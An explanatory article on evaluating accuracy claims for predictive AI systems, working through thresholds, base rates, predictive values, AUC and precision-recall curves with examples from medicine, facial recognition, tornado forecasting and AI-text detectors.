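# Judging accuracy claims for AI forecasting and decision systems

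## Predictions, outcomes and the ways a system can be wrong

Predictive AI systems estimate something their users do not yet know, such as whether a tumour is malignant, whether a benefit claim is fraudulent, or whether it will rain tomorrow. Vendors and public bodies often describe the quality of a system with a single percentage, like "95% accurate". That percentage can measure several different things, and the same test results can produce a very high or very low figure depending on which cases are included in the calculation.

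Many of these systems score cases. ADNEX, a medical model, estimates before surgery the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, the department runs a model that estimates the probability that a request for an advance benefit payment is fraudulent, and an official decides on the high-risk requests. Text detectors score passages by how likely it is that a language model wrote them. Other systems give probabilities for events in the world, such as a storm reaching a coast or a central bank cutting interest rates before June. These questions often differ from one another and their answers come only with time, whereas a claims model applies a single rule to thousands of similar cases. Predictions and outcomes are recorded in the same way for both kinds of system. The outcome that a system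 tries to predict is the *event*, even if it is already a fact that the user doesn't know, such as whether a tumour is malignant or whether a language model wrote a text.

### From a score to an alarm

To turn a probability into a yes-or-no answer, users set a *threshold*, and any probability at or above it raises an *alarm*. Raising the threshold removes some false alarms but also some correct ones, so more events are missed. Lowering it has the opposite effect. Moving the threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error at once unless the system itself also improves.

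The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures this trade-off in the software that British police use to search custody photographs. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was among about 180,000 reference images, and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not.

| Threshold | Searches that miss the right person, when present | Searches that return a wrong person, when the right one is absent |
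| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

The trade-off between correct and false matches changes as the threshold is lowered. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 5.5 percentage points more of the people who are there and raises false matches by 0.2 points. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds only 0.3 points more and raises false matches by 19.5 points.

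Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for facial recognition matches after a review found that the software suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the higher threshold lasted only until the following month. Both percentages include right and wrong matches, so the drop does not show how many genuine leads were lost.

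The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For ADNEX, doctors often use 10%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that, at this threshold, surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. For text detection, Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, recommend a higher threshold where a false accusation does more harm than a missed AI-written text, and a lower one where the missed text does more harm.

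Researchers disagree about how to set the threshold. Jabarian and Imas begin with the one that maximises the gap between the share of AI texts flagged and the share of human texts flagged. Van Calster and colleagues reject that rule for medicine because it treats the two error rates as equally important, which they almost never are. Jabarian and Imas also suggest capping the share of human texts that a detector may flag, for example at 0.5%, and then comparing detectors by how many AI texts they miss. This is closer to how an institution would choose a threshold, but it ignores how many of the texts are AI-written. A cap of 0.5% allows 50 false accusations per 10,000 human-written essays, whether the batch also contains 5,000 AI-written essays or five.

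It also matters whether the developers picked the threshold after seeing the outcomes. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) describes a threshold that would have spared radiologists 43.8% of breast exams without missing a cancer. The researchers set it at the lowest score that any cancer in the test set received, which guaranteed that it would miss none in that set.

### Four results and five proportions

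Once a threshold is in place, every case ends in one of four ways. For example, an invented system examines 10,000 cases, of which 100 are events. It flags 80 of the events and misses 20. Among the 9,900 non-events, it raises 495 false alarms and correctly leaves the other 9,405 unflagged.

| | Event | No event | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 80 true alarms | 495 false alarms | 575 |
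| No alarm | 20 misses | 9,405 correct negatives | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Most claims about yes-or-no predictions come from a table like this one, usually as one or more of five proportions. The *base rate* (in medicine, prevalence) is the share of all cases in which the event occurs. *Sensitivity*, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of events that the system flags. *Specificity* is the share of non-events that it does not flag, and one minus specificity is the false positive rate. *Positive predictive value*, or precision, is the share of flagged cases that are events. *Negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged cases that are non-events.

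The next table compares the invented system with ADNEX. Van Calster and colleagues report that, at the 10% threshold, ADNEX had 414 true alarms, 164 false alarms, 20 misses and 296 correct negatives among 894 women.

| Measure | Divides by | Invented system | ADNEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | all cases | 100 / 10,000 = 1% | 434 / 894 = 49% |
| Sensitivity | all events | 80 / 100 = 80% | 414 / 434 = 95% |
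| Specificity | all non-events | 9,405 / 9,900 = 95% | 296 / 460 = 64% |
| Positive predictive value | all alarms | 80 / 575 = 14% | 414 / 578 = 72% |
| Negative predictive value | all unflagged cases | 9,405 / 9,425 = 99.8% | 296 / 316 = 94% |

ADNEX wrongly flags 36% of the benign tumours, while the invented system wrongly flags only 5% of its non-events. Yet an ADNEX alarm is right 72% of the time and an alarm from the invented system 14% of the time. The main reason is the base rate. When non-events outnumber events by 99 to 1, a small share of them is still a large number of false alarms. (The invented system also gets 94.85% of all cases right, a figure that consists almost entirely of non-events.)

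Sensitivity and specificity start from the outcome and look back at what the system did. Predictive values start from the alarm and look forward to the outcome. A doctor holding a test result is in the second position, because the outcome is the thing that nobody knows yet. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) concludes flatly that sensitivity and specificity "do not inform clinical decisions". That is right if they stand alone. Together with the base rate, however, they determine the predictive value. Write *b* for the base rate, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity. True alarms then make up *b × Se* of all cases and false alarms *(1 − b) × (1 − Sp)*, so:

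positive predictive value = *b × Se* / [*b × Se* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *Sp*)]

For the invented system, the share of alarms that are right is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or 13.9%. The same calculation is quicker in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of the event by *Se* / (1 − *Sp*), here 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, raising them from 1:99 to 16:99. With the same factor of 16, 94% of alarms would be right if half of all cases were events, and 1.6% would be right if one case in a thousand were.

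In real systems, the share of alarms that are correct can vary as widely with the base rate. *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence* (2025) evaluates a model that predicts, from scans without a contrast agent, whether a tumour would light up with one. Its sensitivity was 91.5% and its specificity 74.4%. In the test set, where 89.4% of patients had such a tumour, 96.8% of alarms were correct. At a base rate of 10%, only 28.4% would be correct, while negative predictive value would rise from 51.0% to 98.8%. This recalculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the mix of patients changes, which is not guaranteed.

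At very low base rates, even a fairly sensitive model produces almost nothing but false alarms. *Towards actionable hypotension prediction* (2025) describes a model that predicts when intensive-care patients will start on catecholamines, drugs that raise blood pressure. The base rate was 0.20%. At a threshold with 85% sensitivity and 61% specificity, about one alarm in 230 was correct. Raising the threshold improved that to about one in 150 but cut sensitivity to 70%.

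A system with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. In the invented example, an alarm raises the probability of the event from 1% to 14%, which may well justify an inexpensive second check. A high negative predictive value should also be compared with the base rate. In the example it is 99.8%, but the probability of a non-event was already 99% before the system was used.

### The wrong denominator

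Most misreadings of accuracy claims come from mistaking a share of one group for a share of another. Similar names make this mistake easy. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, uses a made-up year of daily rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct negatives. The 38 false alarms are 32% of the 120 days with a rain forecast, a share meteorologists call the false alarm *ratio*, and 15% of the 260 dry days, which they call the false alarm *rate*.

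Researchers at the University of Essex studied six trials of live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police, in which cameras compared passers-by with a list of wanted people. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reports that only eight of 42 matches were correct, an error rate of 81%. The police put the error rate of the same trials at 0.1%. A privacy advocate explained to Verdict that the researchers had divided the wrong matches by all matches, while the police had divided them by all the faces scanned. Both calculations are correct, but 81% is the relevant figure for an officer deciding whether to stop someone after an alert. The 0.1% is close to an ordinary passer-by's risk of being falsely matched, since nearly everyone who passes is not on the list.

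The force's later results look good whether false alerts are measured against all alerts or all faces. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives 2,067 true alerts out of 2,077 for 2024–25, so about 0.5% of alerts were false. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* mentions more than three million faces, and the ten false alerts come to 0.0003% of those. Neither percentage measures sensitivity, because alert counts leave out the wanted people who walked past the cameras without triggering an alert.

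Misses are often the hardest of the four cells to count, because someone has to check the cases that the system let through. The UK welfare ministry describes its advances model as around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. The share of flagged requests that are fraudulent therefore depends on the base rate. If 1% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, about 3% of flagged requests would be; if 10% were, about 30% would be. The ministry's fairness assessment, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), separates the share of requests that the model flags from the share of flagged requests that an official then confirms as fraud. The second share is a positive predictive value that treats the official's verdict as the truth. The base rate remains uncertain because the ministry has no formal programme of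 random checks to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests, as its top civil servant concedes in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025).

Another system flags housing benefit claims that may be fraudulent. According to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, so the system's predictive value, the share of its flags that were right, was about one-third. This figure doesn't show how much fraud the system missed.

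A system can also do very well on one of these proportions because it does very badly on another. A system that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%, and one that flags nothing has a specificity of 100%. In tests by Jabarian and Imas, the open-source text detector RoBERTa flagged nearly everything when the threshold was set at 0.1. It missed only 0.6% of the passages written by the language model GPT-4.1, but it also flagged 97.7% of the human ones.

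### What "is it accurate?" can mean

Even a complete table describes only one system at one threshold on one set of cases. Van Calster and colleagues sort 32 performance measures into five domains, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* gives doctors seven questions to ask about a clinical AI tool. A forecast can be accurate without being useful. *Forecast verification* gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right and helps almost nobody. A person who asks whether a system is accurate may want to know any of the following.

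- Does it rank well, with higher scores for events than for non-events?
- Are its probabilities right, so that events to which it gives 30% happen about 30% of the time?
- Does it beat an alternative, such as a simple rule, a human expert or a constant forecast of the base rate?
- How sure can we be of the result, with only so many events in the test?
- Will it hold in use, on new cases and with only the information available at the time?
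- Does it improve decisions, by enough to repay the cost of its errors?

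## Percentage correct when the outcome is rare

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, tried to forecast tornadoes. He divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts and stated for each one, usually twice a day, whether conditions favoured a tornado. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) sorts the results into four cells.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
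| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680) out of 2,803, or 96.6%. His percentages stayed high even when his tornado forecasts were poor. In March, only six of 43 came true, and he still scored 94.3%.

Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal. Someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult when tornadoes are so rare.

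The rule that never raises an alarm gets 44 more forecasts right than Finley because it loses his 28 hits but avoids his 72 false alarms. For the same reason, any system gets more cases right than this rule only if more than half of its alarms are right. The invented system from the previous section has 80 true alarms and 495 false ones, so it is right in 94.85% of cases, while the never-alarm rule is right in 99%.

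Percentage correct can even rise when a forecaster discards good forecasts. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, imagines Finley flipping a coin for each tornado forecast and withdrawing about half of them, so that he forecasts as many tornadoes as occur. His hits fall from 28 to 14 and his false alarms from 72 to 37. Although the withdrawals are random, his percentage correct rises to 97.4%.

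### What Gilbert and Peirce proposed

Gilbert's first alternative divides the hits by all occasions on which a tornado was forecast or occurred: 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. This leaves out the 2,680 easy cases, where no tornado was forecast and none occurred. He then adjusted for hits expected by chance. Making 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions would produce an average of 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits, and subtracting these from the top and bottom of the fraction gives 0.216. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero on both measures.

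The philosopher C. S. Peirce took another route a few months later. He imagined a forecaster who knows the answer in a fraction *i* of cases and guesses in the rest, raising alarms at some fixed rate *q* whatever the weather. This forecaster's sensitivity is *i* + (1 − *i*)*q*, and the false positive rate is (1 − *i*)*q*. Subtracting one from the other leaves *i*:

*i* = sensitivity − false positive rate = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

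By Peirce's score, Finley's record matches that of someone who knew the answer 52% of the time. Gilbert's score is much lower because he compares the 72 false alarms with the 123 occasions that involved a tornado or a forecast of one. Peirce compares them with the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so they barely lower the score. Someone deciding whether to take shelter would need to know that 28 of the 100 tornado forecasts came true, rather than either score.

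### How the base rate changes the meaning of an alarm

Bayes' theorem converts the probability of an alarm given an event into the probability of an event given an alarm:

P(event | alarm) = P(alarm | event) × P(event) / P(alarm)

The first term on the right is sensitivity and the second is the base rate. Writing P(alarm) as the sum of the probabilities of true and false alarms gives the previous section's formula for positive predictive value. At a base rate of 1%, 13.9% of the hypothetical system's alarms are correct. At a base rate of 20%, the share is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 80%, although the system still flags 80% of events and 5% of non-events.

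| Base rate | True alarms per 10,000 cases | False alarms | Alarms that are right | All cases right | Never-alarm rule right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 13.9% | 94.85% | 99% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 45.7% | 94.25% | 95% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80.0% | 92.0% | 80% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94.1% | 87.5% | 50% |

As the base rate rises, the system's percentage correct falls, but a larger share of its alarms are correct. Above a base rate of about 6%, the system is correct more often than the never-alarm rule.

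Developers often test on equal numbers of events and non-events. This is an efficient way to estimate sensitivity and specificity, because a random sample would contain few events. But if events are rare in use, a balanced test makes the product look better than it is. On a balanced test, 94% of this system's alarms are right, but for a buyer with a base rate of 1%, only 14% would be. The balanced test also weakens the baseline, so the system appears to beat a trivial rule by 37.5 percentage points, although in use it would lose to that rule by four.

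Some tests contain even more events. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a comparison of four AI-text detectors on 160 academic papers in four categories: human-written, AI-written, mixed, and AI-written then reworked by a person. Three of the four categories included AI-written text, so a detector that flagged every paper would have been right about most of them.

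At the extreme, every case in the test is an event, so the percentage correct is just the sensitivity. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) criticises the company behind the AI-text detector Pangram for advertising an "accuracy" of 99.80% on 1,000 texts that all came from one language model. Another of the company's pages gives only a specificity, with zero false positives on 25,996 student essays. Bender is right that neither page is informative alone, since a detector could match either figure by giving every text the same label. Together, the pages cover both kinds of error, though on different kinds of text.

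### Balanced accuracy, F1 and Matthews correlation

Researchers who know that percentage correct is misleading usually report one of three measures instead, all closely related to the scores that Finley's critics invented.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Doubling it and subtracting one gives Peirce's index. *F1* is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity, which works out as twice the true alarms divided by the sum of all alarms and all events. It uses the same three cells as Gilbert's first ratio and always ranks systems in the same order. The *Matthews correlation* is the ordinary correlation coefficient between alarms and events when both are coded as 0 or 1. With *TP*, *FP*, *FN* and *TN* for true alarms, false alarms, misses and correct negatives, it is:

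(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

Its square is an index that the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed for Finley's forecasts in 1885.

| Measure | Finley | Invented system, base rate 1% | Same system, 20% | Same system, 50% | Never-alarm rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 76.1% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0 |
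| Matthews correlation | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0 by convention |

None of the three gives the never-alarm rule an undeserved high score. Balanced accuracy avoids this by ignoring the base rate, so it can be the same for a system whose alarms are right 14% of the time and one whose alarms are right 94% of the time. It can also favour a worse trade-off between missed events and false alarms. If the invented system lowered its threshold to reach 90% sensitivity and 86% specificity, its balanced accuracy would rise to 88%. At a base rate of 1%, it would find ten more events per 10,000 cases but raise 891 more false alarms.

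False alarms do lower F1, but F1 depends so heavily on the base rate that a score from a balanced test is a poor guide to performance at other base rates. F1 also changes depending on which outcome is called the event. Gilbert noticed this in his own ratio, which was 0.228 for tornadoes and 0.966 for their absence. The vendor of the invented system could report an F1 of 0.97 instead of 0.24 by computing it for non-events.

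The Matthews correlation uses all four cells and gives the same value whichever outcome counts as the event, which makes it the hardest of the three to manipulate. It is also the hardest to interpret, since a user can't work out from a correlation of 0.32 how many alarms to believe or how many events to expect among the unflagged cases. Neither it nor F1 distinguishes false alarms from misses. If the invented system's 495 false alarms and 20 misses were swapped, both scores would stay the same, although the new system would miss 86% of events. Which system is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

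Rare outcomes can make several performance measures misleading at once. *Revisiting performance metrics for prediction with rare outcomes* (Adhikari, Normand and colleagues, 2021) used a clinical registry to predict deaths among patients who had received an aortic valve replacement. It tested several algorithms, including some with a reputation for handling rare outcomes. Every algorithm had high accuracy and a false positive rate below 1%, but each identified less than 7% of the deaths.

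Some of that poor detection came with a positive predictive value of 100%. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 patients die and a model flags 21 of them and nobody else. Its positive predictive value and specificity are both 100%, and it gets 97.2% of cases right, but it misses 279 deaths. Flagging nobody would get 97% right. The proposed replacements for accuracy do reveal the problem here, with a balanced accuracy of 53.5% and an F1 of 0.13. Sensitivity alone, at 7%, would reveal it just as well and in terms that a surgeon can use.

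### AI-writing detectors

The best detectors of AI-written text make far fewer false accusations than the invented system, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with a short story, "The Blue Fighter". Days later, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), The Atlantic reported that the detector Pangram had flagged almost the entire story as AI-generated. Kundizeza denied using AI, and the prize let the award stand after a month-long review. The review included interviews with him and an analysis of metadata from his drafts, according to Mutsaka's *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (2026). The investigators concluded that he had spent 27 hours on the story. The Atlantic defended its article by noting that Pangram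 rated the work of all 25 previous winners as human.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. It flagged one, a false positive rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval 0.0005% to 0.11%). It was much less reliable at catching AI text, missing between 6.5% and 79.8% of abstracts rewritten by language models, depending on the model. The company retired that version in September 2026. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested a newer version, which flagged none of 9,687 human documents and caught 97% of fully AI-written ones. One of that paper's authors works for Pangram.

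Bender warns that a perfect result often points to a faulty test, for example because the detector trained on the same texts. A detector could have trained on published abstracts, but is much less likely to have trained on private application essays. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran detectors on essays that applicants submitted to a US master's programme between 2020 and 2022. Pangram labelled at most 0.1% of them as AI-written, so its low false positive rate on English prose of this kind looks genuine.

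A false positive rate of 0.02% means that the detector flags one human text in 5,000. The chance that a flagged writer is innocent is not necessarily one in 5,000, because it also depends on how common AI-written texts are among those checked and on whether 0.02% is the right rate for that writer. The next table assumes that the detector catches half of all AI-written texts.

| False positive rate | Flags that are right if 0.1% of texts are AI-written | If 1% are | If 10% are |
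| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02% | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 0.11% | 31% | 82% | 98% |
| 2% | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The bottom row matters because error rates vary between populations. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven older detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that two widely downloaded detectors flagged 25.5% and 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh. Those were different tools from Pangram, and Isley and colleagues found no sign that detectors wrongly flagged international applicants more often. There is less evidence on how Pangram performs for African writers. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) cites a blogger's test in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the Pan African Review had published before 2024. This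 is evidence against a large bias, but a sample of 150 cannot rule out a false-positive rate of 2%, and the test used magazine articles rather than short stories. The 25 previous prizewinners are an even smaller sample.

A flag from a good detector is a strong reason to investigate a case, but it can't settle it, because some honest writers will be flagged too, with the same scores as the others. Drafts, timestamps and interviews can tell them apart. Selection also makes false flags more visible than correct results. If readers run a million human-written texts through a detector with a false positive rate of 0.02%, it will flag about 200, and people will hear about those.

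The same calculation applies to a university on a larger scale. Suppose it checks 200,000 essays a year, ten from each of 20,000 students, and 10% are AI-written. A detector that catches half of these and has a false positive rate of 0.02% will flag 10,000 AI-written essays a year. It will also wrongly flag 36 human-written ones, even though more than 99% of its flags are right. At the upper end of Nakajima and Mizuno's interval, it would wrongly flag 198.

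Each student's risk of a false flag also grows with every essay. A student who writes 40 honest essays over four years has about a 0.8% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. In the admissions data, each applicant submitted five essays. Pangram wrongly labelled at most 0.1% of essays as AI-written, but between 0.2% and 0.5% of applicants had at least one essay wrongly labelled.

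The false positive rate depends on what the university treats as an alarm. When Isley and colleagues also counted Pangram's label for partly AI-written text, the rate rose to 1.4–2.8% of essays and 6.3–11.9% of applicants. The university in the example would then wrongly flag at least 2,500 essays a year. Running several detectors and acting if any of them raises an alarm also increases the rate. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated a screen of 23 detectors, each set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, and together they flagged 11.9%.

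### When a low figure misleads

Geolitica, a company formerly called PredPol, sold software that predicted where and when crimes would occur. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (Sankin and Mattu, 2023), an investigation for the news site The Markup, compared 23,631 of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%.

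The 0.4% success rate is a positive predictive value, and whether it is bad depends on how often a randomly chosen area and shift would have matched a crime. Each prediction covered a small area during a single police shift, and most small areas have no crime on most shifts. In a city with 600 such areas, three shifts a day and one burglary a day, a random guess would be right once in 1,800 tries, or 0.06% of the time. Software with a 0.4% success rate would then be right about seven times as often as a random guess. With ten burglaries a day, a random guess would be right 0.56% of the time, and the software would be worse than chance.

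Even in the favourable case, police would have to visit about 250 places for each burglary, so the predictions might still be useless to them. Yet if the software flagged 80 of the 1,800 combinations of area and shift each day, it would classify about 95% of all 1,800 correctly.

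## Discrimination: ranking risky cases above safe ones

The measures so far apply to a system at one threshold. But users who weigh false alarms and missed events differently choose different thresholds, and developers often have to compare systems before anyone has chosen a threshold. They then look at *discrimination*, which is how well a system scores events above non-events. The usual measure is the *AUC* (area under the curve), also known as the c-statistic in medical papers.

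To define it, pick one event and one non-event at random. The AUC is the probability that the event has the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(event scores higher) + ½ × P(scores are equal)

The AUC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had an AUC of 0.91 among the 894 women in its test. If a doctor picked at random one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, ADNEX would give the first a higher probability of malignancy 91% of the time.

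### An AUC by hand

Suppose a system scores six cases, three of which are events. The table lowers the threshold past one case at a time.

| Threshold | Case with that score | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | event | 1/3 | 0 | 1/1 |
| 0.8 | non-event | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | event | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | non-event | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
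| 0.3 | event | 3/3 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| 0.1 | non-event | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/6 |

Three events and three non-events make nine pairs. The event at 0.9 outscores all three non-events, the one at 0.6 outscores two, and the one at 0.3 outscores one. The event scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

The "curve" in the name is the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic, a term from signal detection), which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is too high to raise any alarms. Lowering the threshold past an event moves the curve up by a third, and lowering it past a non-event moves the curve right by a third. The area underneath consists of three strips, each a third wide, with heights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the total area is again 0.67. The two calculations agree because each strip belongs to one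 non-event, and its height is the share of events that score higher than that non-event. Random scores would produce a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 below it.

### What a high AUC leaves open

The invented system from the earlier sections flags 80% of events and 5% of non-events, which gives one point on its ROC curve. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, that point is enough to calculate the AUC. The threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the average non-event and 0.842 below the average event, so the averages are 2.487 standard deviations apart. In the same units, the difference between a random event's score and a random non-event's score has a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is therefore the share of a standard normal distribution below 2.487/√2, or 0.96. Even with this AUC, about six in seven of the system's alarms are false at a base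 rate of 1%.

The next table makes the same assumption for other AUCs, again with a base rate of 1%.

| AUC | Events caught at a 5% false positive rate | Alarms that are right | Events caught at a 0.1% false positive rate | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 32% | 6% | 3% | 22% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 80% | 14% | 27% | 73% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 16% | 58% | 85% |

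At a 5% false positive rate, only 17% of a system's alarms would be correct even if it caught every event. The AUC covers all thresholds, so it doesn't show which trade-off a user will get.

Real scores may not follow normal distributions, and systems with the same AUC can then behave very differently. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two systems with an AUC of 0.8. One, with "good early retrieval", has many events among its highest scores, while the other, with "poor early retrieval", has few events there but also few among its lowest scores. Their score distributions imply the following.

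| | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Events caught when 1% of non-events are flagged | 32% | 4% |
| Non-events flagged when 95% of events are caught | 81% | 53% |

A fraud team that can investigate only a few cases would want the system with good early retrieval, while a screening programme that must catch almost every case would want the other system.

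The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The order and the AUC of 0.91 would stay the same. But no probability could exceed 1%, so all 434 women with malignant tumours would fall below the usual 10% threshold for recommending advanced surgery.

### The precision-recall curve

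The *precision-recall curve* plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. Researchers usually calculate the area under it as *average precision*, which is the precision with the threshold set at each event's score, averaged over the events. For the six cases above, this is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.76.

A perfect ranking scores 1 here too, but a random ranking scores roughly the base rate, because about that share of its alarms is right at any threshold. That is about 0.5 for the six cases and 0.01 when one case in a hundred is an event. An average precision of 0.30 would therefore be well below the random score in the first setting and far above it in the second.

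Replacing each non-event in the example with ten that have similar scores would leave the AUC at 0.67, because events would score higher in 60 of the 90 pairs. Average precision would fall to 0.43, because ten false alarms would now come before the second event. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a larger example, in which the ROC curve stays the same but average precision drops from 0.918 to 0.463 when the base rate falls from 50% to 5%. At one threshold, the share of alarms that are right drops from 94.4% to 47.2%.

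### The dispute over rare events

Many researchers hold that the ROC curve flatters systems when events are rare, and that the precision-recall curve should replace it. Saito and Rehmsmeier make the case in roughly four steps:

- When events are rare, a low false positive rate can still mean a great many false alarms.
- The ROC curve looks the same however rare the events are.
- Readers who see a good ROC curve therefore expect reliable alarms and don't get them.
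- The precision-recall curve shows directly how many alarms are right, so it is the better guide.

They support this by re-testing tools that search genomes for microRNA genes. In one test, only 111 of 13,555 candidates were real. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but its precision-recall area was 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUC of only 0.772 but a precision-recall area of 0.106. Both were well above the no-skill precision-recall area of 0.008, but would still give a laboratory mostly false leads.

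Everyone in this dispute accepts that rare events bring many false alarms and that the ROC curve leaves out the base rate. They disagree about whether leaving it out is a fault. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, argue that the curve is useful because it leaves out the base rate. They simulated systems of fixed quality on 10,000 cases with base rates of 1%, 10% and 50%. The typical AUC stayed constant while the precision-recall area changed drastically. In their view, AUC describes the system itself, while the precision-recall area also depends on the dataset used to test it. Anyone who knows the base rate can use the formula for positive predictive value to calculate the share of alarms that are correct at any point on the ROC curve.

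This defence works only if the extra non-events resemble the old ones. When Richardson and colleagues added non-events that were very easy to recognise, the AUC rose but the precision-recall area did not change. In the six-case example, adding 97 non-events that score below every event lifts the AUC from 0.67 to 0.99, while average precision remains 0.76. Ecologists predicting where a species lives can inflate the AUC by accident if they widen the map to include places where the species obviously could not survive. A high AUC on a rare event may therefore just mean that most of the non-events were easy to recognise, which is a better reason for suspicion than rarity itself.

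#### Which mistakes count most

Even if the precision-recall *curve* is informative, its *area* may be a poor way to choose between systems. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove how the two areas are related. Let *t* run over the scores of the events, let *FPR(t)* be the share of non-events that score above *t*, let *A(t)* be the share of all cases that do, and let *b* be the base rate. Then:

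AUC = 1 − average of *FPR(t)*

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − *b*) × average of [*FPR(t)* / *A(t)*]

Few cases score above a high *t*, so dividing by *A(t)* gives extra weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking. In the six-case example, the AUC rises to 0.78 whether we swap the scores of the non-event at 0.8 and the event at 0.6, or those of the non-event at 0.5 and the event at 0.3. Average precision rises to 0.87 after the first swap but only to 0.81 after the second. The choice between the areas should therefore depend on whether mistakes at the top matter most, which is a separate question from how rare the events are.

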